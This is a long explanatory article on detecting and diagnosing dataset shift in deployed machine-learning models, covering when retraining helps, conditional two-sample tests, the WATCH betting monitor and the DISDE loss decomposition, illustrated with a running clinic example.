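After the extra referrals, no new rule could avoid any of the rise of 6.7 percentage points, so retraining can't help. After the change of definition, a new rule could avoid the whole rise of 9 points, because calling patients with high readings ill would bring the error back to 10%. In the epidemic, a new rule could avoid 24 points of the 30-point rise, but not the other 6.

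Hinder and colleagues, whose example with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 appeared earlier, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to consistent training methods, which come arbitrarily close to the best model of their type given enough data. If the lowest possible loss stays constant, retraining on new data improves a model trained this way if and only if the old model's loss has risen. The result justifies the common practice of retraining after an error-based alarm, but only when the lowest possible loss stays constant.

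If the lowest possible loss can change, both kinds of mistake are possible. Hinder and colleagues give a small example of each:

- The inputs are 0 and 1, and each input's label is the same number. Later, random noise flips a third of the labels. The rule "the label equals the input" goes from no errors to 33% errors, but it is still the best rule. An operator who retrained would gain nothing.
- There are four equally common cases: input −1 with label 0, input 0 with label 0, input 0 with label 1, and input 1 with label 1. A rule that predicts 1 above −0.5 is wrong on one case in four, and no rule can do better. Then the third case moves to input 0.5. The old rule is still wrong on one case in four, but a cut-off at 0.25 would now make no errors. (The paper gives the old rule's error as one half in both periods, which must be a slip.)

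The first kind of mistake can happen only if the lowest possible loss rises, and the second only if it falls. An operator can't detect either change by watching the old model's errors, because the lowest possible loss on new data depends on models that nobody has trained yet. Training a candidate model on recent labels gives an estimate of that loss.

### Which shifts force a new model

Hinder and colleagues also show that concept shift always prevents one model from being close to the best possible both before and after the shift if the model predicts probabilities for two labels, the loss is squared error, and the type of model is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. Without concept shift, a single model of this type can do well throughout. The faulty kits show why the measure of loss matters. The best probabilities change from 1/3 and 0.014 for the two readings to 0.10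 for both, so the clinic needs a new model of the probabilities, but calling everybody well is still the best rule for labels.

For less flexible models, covariate shift alone can be enough. In an example from the proofs, known as the XOR problem, each input consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive if both have the same sign. In the first period, the first number is always negative, so the label is positive whenever the second number is negative. In the next period, the first number is always positive, so the label is positive whenever the second number is positive. The labelling rule is the same in both periods.

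A linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly in either period, but it has to reverse its predictions between the two. The old model therefore gets every new case wrong, and no single straight line works well for both periods. A decision tree can classify every case correctly by checking the sign of one number and then the sign of the other. Hinder and colleagues conclude that covariate shift never requires an operator to discard old training data for decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and certain neural networks, but may require it for linear models.

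An existing tree can still fail after the shift. If it was trained only on the first period, it could fit that period perfectly by checking the second number alone, and it would then get every case in the next period wrong, just like the linear classifier. But the operator can fix the tree by adding new cases to its old training data, whereas no linear classifier would do well on the two periods combined.

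The paper separates these situations with two definitions. Strong model drift means that no model of the given type is near the best of that type in both periods. Weak model drift means that at least one model was near the best in the first period and no longer is. The XOR example causes strong drift for linear classifiers but only weak drift for trees. With a consistent training method, retraining always helps under strong drift and can help only if there is at least weak drift. If the data always determine a unique best model, the two definitions are equivalent, and all consistent methods for that type of model need retraining at the same times.

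### An experiment with both shifts

To measure these effects, Hinder and colleagues used eight artificial datasets and three real ones, on electricity prices, forest cover and weather. They shuffled the real data to remove any existing drift. They divided the inputs with a random decision tree to create two input distributions, and switched labels to create two labelling rules. Combining these gave four versions of each dataset, so the researchers could change the inputs, the labelling rule, both or neither. They trained eight types of classifier on one version and tested them on another, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

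Covariate shift and concept shift each lowered accuracy for every classifier on every dataset, except that the results for two linear classifiers under covariate shift were inconclusive on one dataset. Changing both the inputs and the labelling rule lowered accuracy more than changing the inputs alone. Either shift could therefore trigger an error-based detector, as at the clinic.

The researchers then trained classifiers on a mixture of old and new data. This improved on training with old data alone in nearly every case, but the two shifts left different results:

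| Shift between the old and new data | Accuracy after training on both, compared with no shift |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mostly no clear difference |
| Concept shift | Lower |

Old cases were therefore mostly harmless after a covariate shift but held the classifiers back after a concept shift. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the most use of the additional data after a covariate shift, while the two linear classifiers and naive Bayes made no use of it. This agrees with the theory, since the flexible models could fit both periods at once. So an operator who gets an alarm needs to know which shift caused it before deciding whether to keep the old data, and the error rate doesn't show this. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between loss and real drift "rather vague" and describes error-based detection as generally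 unsuitable for monitoring data for drift.

Switched labels are a severe form of concept shift, so the experiment may be more extreme than what operators usually face. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, cite a newer study in which drift raised the loss only marginally on real datasets. In that study, concept shift was more harmful than covariate shift on artificial streams, but not on the real datasets.

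### Do the alarms correspond to real changes?

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Part of its argument concerns how data is divided into windows. Suppose a measurement's average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits the data in the middle compares an average of about 2.5 with one of about 7.5, so it finds only half of the real difference between the start and the end. An earlier split describes the start more accurately but the end less accurately, and a later split does the reverse. The difference a detector finds therefore depends partly on where the data is split.

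This is a strong objection to inferring the date or size of a change from an alarm, but a weaker one to the alarm itself. If nothing has changed, the data on both sides of any split come from the same distribution, so a well-calibrated test will keep its false-alarm rate wherever the split falls. A poor split mainly makes real changes harder to detect. In the example, a difference of 5 would still be easy to detect because the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 at each step.

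Their other objection is harder to answer. In most real streams, nobody knows when the data changed, so researchers usually judge a detector by how much accuracy improves when they retrain or reset a classifier after its alarms. This favours detectors that raise alarms often, as in the benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, because recent cases tend to resemble the next one.

To test this, Gower-Winter and colleagues compared detectors against simpler strategies on 11 real or partly controlled streams. The table shows accuracy on four of the streams.

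| Method | Electricity | Insects, abrupt changes | Insects, incremental changes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 68.1% |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% | 69.6% |
| Naive Bayes, reset by DDM | 82.4% | 61.2% | 52.5% | 71.1% |
| Naive Bayes, reset by ADWIN | 82.3% | 63.2% | 52.6% | 70.7% |
| Naive Bayes, reset at fixed intervals | 86.3% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 73.2% |
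| Random forest, retrained on recent data | 81.9% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 72.1% |
| Random forest, retrained on all data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 55.0% | 79.1% |

On the electricity data, both detectors improved naive Bayes by about 6 percentage points, but repeating the last label did better. This result also weakens the earlier evidence for DDM, which came from the same market. On nine of the 11 streams, resetting naive Bayes at fixed intervals beat resetting it after DDM's alarms.

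The two exceptions were the insect streams, which are also the ones where Souza and colleagues had controlled the changes. On these streams, DDM and ADWIN raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, while fixed resets raised it little or lowered it. Resetting every 60 recordings may have left too few recordings to learn six kinds of insect, so a longer interval might have narrowed the gap. Still, these results are some evidence that detectors can contribute more than frequent retraining.

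The type of classifier mattered more than the detector. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did well on most streams when the researchers retrained them on a fixed schedule. The researchers tested one forest that kept all its data and one that discarded old data. They also gave the same schedule to an adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors to replace individual trees. On every stream, one or the other of the ordinary forests beat the adaptive one, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Discarding old data was better by 3 to 7 points on the insect streams but worse by 7 on the weather data.

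Gower-Winter and colleagues say that their findings do not make drift detection pointless, and they recommend studying where and how data change as well as when. Their experiments cast doubt on using accuracy gains as proof of detection, but not on the evidence from streams with known changes or on the usefulness of an alarm to someone who wants to investigate the cause. In their tests, they also assumed that labels arrived promptly and that retraining required no resources, which gives frequent retraining an advantage it may not have in practice.

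### Detection when retraining is limited

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) limited how many times a model could be retrained and added a delay before each new model took effect. When the model was fixed between retrainings, retraining on a regular schedule beat both ADWIN and a simple error threshold after abrupt and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 points on artificial data. The threshold used up much of its retraining allowance on noise before the change, and ADWIN tended to miss gradual changes. Alarms were more useful than a schedule only when the data alternated between two labelling rules. When a linear model updated after every label, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons.

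An error-based detector can fail when labels are rare, as happened with a fraud dataset that Dasari rejected for the main experiment. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the error rate very volatile. In 51 of 54 trial settings, ADWIN's false alarms used up its entire retraining allowance before the date chosen for the change.

Resetting a model after a correct alarm can increase its error. Vaquet and Hinder generated 500 streams of each of four artificial types, each with one abrupt concept shift at a known time. Their models learned continuously and also reset after each alarm. When the labels flipped, detecting the change clearly reduced the error. When the labelling rule moved only slightly, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than streams where the model kept learning without any resets. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations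 of stream, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. A reset discards everything the model has learned, most of which is still correct after a small concept shift.

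## Tests that compare labels on similar inputs

To isolate concept shift, a test has to compare old and new labels for matching inputs. The clinic can do this for each reading separately, but most real inputs never repeat exactly, so a test needs another way to match them.

A test that compares inputs and labels jointly can't isolate a change of meaning. After the extra referrals, the number of patients who are ill and have a high reading rises from 90 to 160 per 1,000. The test would detect this change, although patients with any given reading are as likely to be ill as before. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns that standard tests on joint data may reject the null hypothesis only because the distribution of inputs has changed.

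### Matching by reweighting

One solution is to reweight the old cases until their inputs have the same distribution as the new ones. Each old case gets the weight Puse(x)/Ptrain(x), called the density ratio. After the extra referrals, this is 0.48/0.27 = 1.78 for a high reading and 0.52/0.73 = 0.71 for a low one. The reweighted old cases show how many patients should be ill if only the inputs have changed. Per 1,000 new patients:

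| Event | Ill with a high reading, expected | Ill with a high reading, actual | Ill with a low reading, expected | Ill with a low reading, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More referrals | 160 | 160 | 7 | 7 |
| Wider definition | 90 | 180 | 10 | 10 |
| Epidemic | 160 | 360 | 7 | 40 |
| More referrals and wider definition | 160 | 320 | 7 | 7 |

The comparison covers only inputs that occur in both periods, since P(Y|X) is undefined for inputs that don't occur. For complex inputs, operators usually estimate the ratio of new to old input density by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability q of being new, the estimated ratio for that input is q/(1 − q).

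Reweighting is unreliable for inputs that are rare in the old data. If one in 1,000 patients in the old data had a certain input and one in ten patients in the new data has it, each patient in the old data with that input gets a weight of 100. The expected result for a tenth of the new patients then depends on a few labels. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) raises this problem and proposes a test based on generative models instead.

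Continuous inputs create a more basic difficulty. Suppose patients with readings near 5.5 used to be well and are now ill. If the clinic records enough decimal places, no new reading equals an old one. An unchanged but very jagged rule could then fit all the data by assigning "well" to each of the old readings and "ill" to each of the new ones. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that no useful test can limit false alarms for all such rules. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every unchanged relation, it detects any given change at most 5% of the time.

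Every usable test for continuous inputs therefore relies on a further assumption, for example that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. The clinic's two readings do not have this problem because each occurs more than once.

Lee and colleagues describe two general approaches. One uses the density ratio. The other marks each case "old" or "new" and tests whether the mark still helps to predict the label once the input is known. Many such tests already exist, but they assume that the number of cases with each mark is random. Lee and colleagues therefore draw the number of old cases at random and discard a few cases to match it.

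### A rank test for two batches

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, use the density ratio in a test based on ranks. It works as follows:

1. Split the old and new labelled cases into a part for training and a part for testing.
2. On the training part, train one classifier to tell old from new using the inputs, and another using the inputs and labels together. The first gives the density ratio. Combining the two gives a score for each case, Ptrain(y|x)/Puse(y|x), which is low if the label has become more common for that input.
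3. Put each new test case in a group with m old ones, using different old cases for each group.
4. Rank the new case's score within its group, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and weight each member of the group by its density ratio.
5. Average the ranks over all the groups. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the average should be close to 0.5. Report a concept shift if it is significantly lower.

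After the clinic widens its definition, the score is 0.5 for ill patients with high readings, 2 for well patients with high readings, and 1 for everyone with a low reading. The lowest score becomes twice as common, and the average rank falls to 0.42 when the groups are large.

The paper's title can mislead because covariate shift is the test's null hypothesis, so a rejection is evidence that the shift is not just a covariate shift. The journal version has a clearer title, *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2024).

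The test is only as reliable as the estimated density ratio. In one simulation, Hu and Lei changed the distribution of five inputs but not the relation between the inputs and the label, so every rejection was a false alarm. The table shows how often false alarms occurred in a test with a 5% target rate and groups of 50 old cases.

| Source of the density ratio | 200 new cases | 5,000 new cases |
|---|---|---|
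| Logistic regression | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Neural network | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Random forest | 21.5% | 100% |
| True ratio, with the random forest's scores | 3.9% | 5.6% |

The random forest's false alarms became more frequent with more data, because the test was then sensitive enough to detect the errors in the forest's weights. The last row shows that the forest's errors in the scores didn't have this effect. Bad scores can make the test miss a change, but they don't cause false alarms. In *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics with Application to Conditional Distribution Testing*, Chen and Lei find that a later version of the test also needs only some of its estimates to be accurate in order to be valid.

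An operator doesn't know the true ratio, so false alarms can be hard to tell from real ones. Hu and Lei divided measurements of aircraft-wing noise by air speed and removed speed from the inputs. With logistic regression, the test strongly rejected an unchanged relation (p = 0.003 or less). With a neural network, it found no evidence against one (p between 0.29 and 0.50). Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because it distinguished the two sets of inputs better. But speed may well have affected the noise in ways the remaining inputs don't capture, as age did at the clinic, so the neural network's test may have missed a real concept shift.

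### Measuring each part of a change

An operator may also want to know how much of a change lies in the inputs and how much in their relation to the labels. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure both with a method called DetectShift. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new cases, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergence of the joint distribution splits in two ways, matching the two factorisations of P(X,Y):

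total = inputs + labels given inputs = labels + inputs given labels

At the clinic, the parts are:

| Event | Total | Inputs | Labels given inputs | Labels | Inputs given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More referrals | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Wider definition | 0.062 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Epidemic | 0.311 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.311 | 0 |
| More referrals and wider definition | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.019 |

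The zeros identify covariate shift, pure concept shift and label shift, in that order. The last row has no zero, so none of the three standard types explains that change by itself.

DetectShift uses classifiers that distinguish old cases from new to estimate the total shift and the shift in inputs. It subtracts the second from the first to get the shift in labels given inputs. To test whether this shift is larger than chance would produce, it estimates P(Y|X) from the old and new cases together, then repeatedly replaces the new cases' labels with random draws from that estimate and recalculates the shift. If the estimate of P(Y|X) is poor, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target. The other tests don't have this weakness when the labels are categories.

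Maia Polo and colleagues tried DetectShift on mixtures of two collections of handwritten digits. It detected a change in the images but none in the relation between images and digits. Reweighting the training data to match the new images then made a classifier more accurate. In another experiment, they changed only the frequencies of the labels in collections of photographs and product reviews. DetectShift detected a change in P(Y|X), as it should under label shift, so a positive result does not necessarily mean that the definition of a label has changed.

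### Betting on each new label

Batch tests suit a single comparison between two periods. An operator who repeats a 5% test every week on unchanged data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Tests based on betting avoid this because their false-alarm limit covers the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks.

Suppose the clinic starts with a stake of 1 and bets that illness among patients with high readings has become more common. The stake doubles whenever such a patient is ill and halves whenever one is well. If the chance of illness is still 1/3, the average multiplier is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its stake by 20. The clinic can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

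The alarm sounds when ill patients outnumber well ones by five, which brings the stake to 32. Without a change, the probability that it ever sounds is 1/32. If the definition widened just before the betting began, the alarm takes an average of 15 patients with high readings, or about 56 patients in all. A later change takes longer to detect. After 100 high readings under the old definition, the stake will typically have fallen to about 2⁻³³, and reaching 32 would then take about 115 more high readings. Practical methods therefore vary their bets or keep starting new ones.

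A conformal test uses ranks in place of the known probabilities in the clinic's bet. It scores how unusual each new case is and converts the score's rank among earlier scores into a p-value. If every ordering of the cases is equally likely, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) multiplies the returns from bets on successive p-values and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated chance of ever raising a false alarm.

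Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, ranks each new case only against cases with the same label, so changes in label frequencies have no effect. On 9,298 scanned digits, he found strong evidence that digits of the same kind had started to look different. The stake grew to about 10¹⁰, mostly over the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set.

Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in P(X|Y), as in the 2012 definition for problems where the label causes the inputs. At the clinic, his test could raise an alarm after the extra referrals, because they also change P(high|ill). But he notes that the same method can condition on any feature with finitely many values. The clinic can therefore test for a change in P(Y|X) by ranking each patient's label against those of earlier patients with the same reading.

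### How WATCH works

Grouping cases by input isn't practical when there are many possible inputs. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, combine betting with reweighting instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model.
2. When a new label arrives, calculate how far the model's prediction was from it. This is the case's score.
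3. Calculate the share of scores, among the calibration cases and the new one, that are at least as large, breaking ties at random. This is the p-value, and a large error gives a small one.
4. Multiply the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, which bets on small p-values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. WATCH divides its stake among the three bets and adjusts the division as it goes.
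5. Run a second monitor in the same way on the inputs alone, with a score based on the distance to the nearest neighbour.
6. If the second monitor's stake passes a threshold, start estimating the density ratio, and weight the calibration scores by it in step 3.
7. Raise the main alarm if the first monitor's stake reaches its own threshold.

The weights let the main monitor tolerate mild covariate shift. Suppose a hospital's model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and more young adults start to arrive. The calibration set already contains young adults, so WATCH can give their scores more weight. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, that is evidence that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are wrong.

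If only the input monitor raises an alarm, WATCH diagnoses a mild covariate shift. If only the main monitor does, it diagnoses a concept shift. If both do, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH's tolerance for mild shifts on medical expenditure data. They changed the mix of people without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. An unweighted conformal test still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On a mixture of clean and artificially brightened photographs, WATCH tolerated mild and moderate brightening but raised an alarm for severe brightening.

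### Detection delays

Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with a method that tracks the model's performance directly, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). In this comparison, that method monitored how often the correct value fell outside the model's prediction interval. The table shows how many cases each method needed, on average, to detect a harmful concept shift.

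| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Direct tracking, same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 cases between false alarms | Direct tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike rentals | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times as fast under the stricter limit on false alarms. Under the looser limit, which allows occasional false alarms as long as they are far apart on average, the methods were nearly equal on two of the three datasets. For this comparison, WATCH in effect starts a new bet at every case and adds up the stakes, so earlier losses matter less. WATCH also ran in about a second, while direct tracking took one to four minutes.

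Unweighted conformal tests detected changes about as quickly as WATCH on all three datasets, so the benefit of weighting is that it avoids alarms about mild covariate shift.

These delays are all measured in labelled patients. If the clinic sees 20 patients a day and a diagnosis takes 30 days, a delay of 116 patients becomes about 36 days, and one of 537 becomes about 57. Late labels can also cause a false alarm. If the clinic confirms illness within a week but takes a month to rule it out, most of its recent labelled patients will be ill, even if the definition of illness hasn't changed. The clinic can avoid this by waiting until every patient from a given week has a diagnosis. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) mentions an extension of direct tracking that replaces missing labels with a second model's estimates of the error. If the second model is fixed, this extension is another input-only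 detector.

### The corrected theorem

The limit on false alarms requires each p-value to be independent of the earlier ones when nothing relevant has changed. Otherwise, the bets may not be fair. The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that correct weights always guarantee this. The fifth version withdraws the claim and gives a counterexample with three observations:

- The first two are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1.
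- If they were 0 and then 1, the third is always 1. If they were 1 and then 0, it is always 0. If they were equal, it is another fair flip.

Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who bets on a small third p-value only in those cases gains 8.3% on average, even though the null hypothesis is true.

The corrected theorem adds the condition that each observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to review the theory. They point out that cases are independent under WATCH's null hypothesis, so the condition always holds there and the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

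Two other problems matter more in practice. To save computation, WATCH stops adding to its calibration set once it starts reweighting, so all later p-values depend on the same calibration cases and are not fully independent. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee then requires either a fresh calibration set for each case or one large enough to represent the old scores exactly. With a small calibration set, an alarm might result from an unrepresentative sample. The second problem is that successive cases may be related, as they were when married couples visited the clinic one after the other. *The Premise Is the Problem* describes how this dependence can carry over to the scores through a forecasting model's errors, and how updating the model can strengthen the dependence.

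### When both monitors raise an alarm

The table applies WATCH's diagnosis to the clinic, assuming that both monitors have enough data and suitable scores.

| Event | Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More referrals | Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | Yes |
| Wider definition | No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | Yes |
| New machine gives very high readings | Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Yes |
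| Epidemic | Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | No |
| More referrals and wider definition | Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | No |

The rule fails when the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, as they usually do under label shift. An operator who trusts the diagnosis may then keep old training data that worsen the model's performance.

Badly estimated weights can also cause a main alarm after reweighting. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, WATCH raised an alarm when it estimated the density ratio with logistic regression, because the shift was too extreme for that estimator. It adapted to the same shift when it used a neural network.

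An operator can resolve a double alarm by comparing labels where old and new inputs overlap. After the combined change at the clinic, 320 of every 1,000 patients have high readings and are ill, while reweighting predicts 160. The old data contain plenty of high readings, so the inputs overlap there. Checking the weights separately would also help. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes a sequential test that can confirm that the reweighted old inputs are close enough to the new ones. If the weights pass and the main alarm continues, a concept shift is the more likely explanation. But the test requires weights fixed in advance, and WATCH keeps updating its weights.

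### Choosing the scores

The diagnosis also depends on the scores. With only two possible readings, every patient at the clinic has a neighbour with the same reading, so the nearest-neighbour distance is always zero. The input monitor would not respond to the extra referrals, and reweighting would never start. But high readings produce larger prediction errors, so the main monitor would eventually raise an alarm, and WATCH would wrongly diagnose a concept shift. Using the reading itself as the input score would prevent this.

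The main score can cause the opposite mistake. If the score is the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability, the wider definition lowers the average p-value only from 0.50 to 0.49. Even with the best constant ε, it would take more than 5,000 patients for the stake to grow a hundredfold. If the score keeps the sign of the difference, so that unexpected illness and unexpected health lie at opposite ends, about 130 patients are enough. Betting directly on the labels of patients with high readings, at the odds used earlier, would take about 78.

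*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses another score for concept shift, the distance from a case to the nearest one with the same label. This score can reveal a label that appears among inputs where it had never occurred. At the clinic, it would miss the wider definition because some patients with high readings already counted as ill.

### How many labels the clinic needs

Suppose the clinic knows from a large training set that one in three patients with a high reading used to be ill, and wants to detect a rise to two in three. It uses a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. With p0 for the old chance of illness and p1 for the new one, the normal approximation gives the number of labels as

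n = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

For a change from 1/3 to 2/3, this is 12.4, so the clinic needs about 13 labelled patients with high readings. Because patients come in whole numbers, the actual rates differ slightly. An alarm at 8 or more ill patients out of 13 has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% and a detection rate of 76%. Only 27% of patients have high readings, so if the clinic chooses patients at random, it has to label about 48.

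| What the clinic compares | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Illness among patients with high readings, choosing only those patients | 13 |
| Illness among patients with high readings, choosing patients at random | 48 |
| Illness among all patients, choosing patients at random | 84 |

The method in the last row is equivalent to monitoring the error rate of a model that predicts that every patient is well. It needs more labels because patients with low readings add noise but no information about the change. Hu and Lei's rank test would need about 85 new patients at the clinic, plus those used to train its classifiers.

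Choosing only patients with high readings requires the fewest labels, but the clinic must already know which readings the change affects. If the new definition had affected patients with low readings instead, the clinic would have missed it. Smaller changes take many more labels to detect, since the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the change. When the retirement home opened, illness among patients with high readings rose from 33% to 47%. Detecting that rise would take about 81 patients with high readings, or 300 chosen at random.

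A clinic that labels only novel inputs could miss a change of definition entirely. The wider definition affects patients with ordinary readings, and the clinic would not label any of them. In the version where readings run from 0 to 10 and the official cut-off falls from 5.4 to 3, the clinic might label only patients with readings above 10. Every label would then agree with the model, because these patients count as ill under both definitions. But the model would be wrong about 25% of patients with ordinary readings. A random sample of ten of those patients would include at least one error 94% of the time.

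## How much of a loss in accuracy comes from each shift

A test such as WATCH can indicate that P(Y|X) has changed, but it doesn't measure how much the change has reduced accuracy. An operator may need to know this before choosing a remedy. If most of the loss comes from a change in the inputs, it may be enough to reweight the old data or label more cases of an unfamiliar kind. If most of it comes from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, the operator may need new labels for familiar cases, or a variable that nobody recorded.

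With labels from both periods, the obvious approach is to change one thing at a time. Suppose the clinic's rule predicts that everybody is well, and the extra referrals coincide with the wider definition of illness. The error rate rises from 10% to 32.7%. If we change the referrals first, they add 6.7 percentage points and the new definition adds 16. If we change the definition first, it adds 9 points and the referrals add 13.7. The answers differ because the new definition affects patients with high readings, so it adds more errors when the clinic has more of those patients.

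### A decomposition through shared inputs

Cai and colleagues take a middle course with a method called DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition". It compares the two periods on a shared distribution S, which gives an input a high probability only if that input is common in both:

S(x) ∝ Ptrain(x) Puse(x) / (Ptrain(x) + Puse(x))

The method needs four averages of the model's loss, which can simply be its error rate:

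- A is the loss on old inputs with the old relation between inputs and labels.
- B is the loss on shared inputs with the old relation.
- C is the loss on shared inputs with the new relation.
- D is the loss on new inputs with the new relation.

The total rise in loss is D − A, and it splits exactly:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A measures the effect of a larger share of hard but familiar inputs. It is positive if the model already did worse on the inputs the two periods share than on its training data as a whole. C − B measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and labels, since the inputs stay the same. D − C measures the effect of inputs that are common in use but were rare or absent in training.

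The table shows the clinic's results in percentage points of error. In the fourth row, the new machine also gives a very high reading to one patient in ten, 80% of whom are ill, and the share of low readings falls to 42%. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Event | Hard familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare inputs | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More referrals | 3.0 | 0 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
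| Wider definition | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Both | 3.0 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Both, and very high readings | 3.9 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 30.6 |
| Epidemic | 3.0 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 30.0 |

When both events happen, the changed relation accounts for 12.1 points, between the 9 and 16 points from the two simple orders. This split depends on measuring one part of the input shift under the old relation and the other part under the new one, a choice that Cai and colleagues point out is somewhat arbitrary.

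The epidemic has the largest figure for a changed relation, even though the definition of illness stayed the same. DISDE can also use the label instead of the inputs, and then it measures label shift. The clinic's rule misclassifies every ill patient and no well ones, both before and after the epidemic, so this version attributes all 30 points to the change in label frequencies.

DISDE measures how much a shift harmed a particular model, which can differ from the size of the shift. The loss it attributes to concept shift can therefore be zero even when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. The faulty test kits, for example, left the rule's error rate unchanged, so there was no loss to divide between the two shifts.

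### Estimating the shared losses

Nobody can collect patients from the shared distribution, so Cai and colleagues reweight the patients they have:

1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each or correcting for unequal numbers.
2. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss on the old cases to get B, and on the new cases to get C. The unweighted averages give A and D.

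After the extra referrals, an old patient with a high reading gets a weight of 0.64 and one with a low reading gets 0.42. These weights can't exceed 1, so a few unusual patients can't dominate the result as easily as with the density ratio. The new labels are needed only to estimate averages, which usually takes far fewer labels than training a model.

Unlike Chen and Xia's estimator, DISDE never pairs an old input with a different new one, but it needs some overlap between the inputs from the two periods. The decomposition is invalid if there is no overlap and may be misleading if there is very little. Suppose the definition of illness widens, and the new machine gives 99% of patients a very high reading and the other 1% a high one. The error rate rises by 70 percentage points, and DISDE attributes 33 of them to a changed relation, but it can compare old and new labels for only 1% of the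 new patients. An operator should therefore report, along with the decomposition, how many new cases resemble old ones.

### Experiments with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had partly constructed. The census experiments predict employment, and the satellite experiments predict land use, using features computed by a neural network as inputs.

| Experiment | Hard familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare inputs |
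|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The first three rows match how the researchers altered the data. Leaving out education changed the relation between the inputs and the outcome, and selecting by age changed the inputs. The estimates were also fairly precise, with standard errors below 1 point under the researchers' recommended method.

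The figures are a less reliable guide to which remedy will work. For the model trained only on young people, collecting data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. For the model trained on too many young people, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%, even though DISDE attributed most of that model's loss to rare inputs, which would normally suggest collecting more data. Reweighting worked because the training data contained some people of every age.

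The 0.0 for a changed relation in the second row applies only to people aged 25 or under, because the shared distribution contains nobody older. Any accuracy lost to a changed relation among older people would count as a loss from rare inputs.

### How often a changed relation dominates

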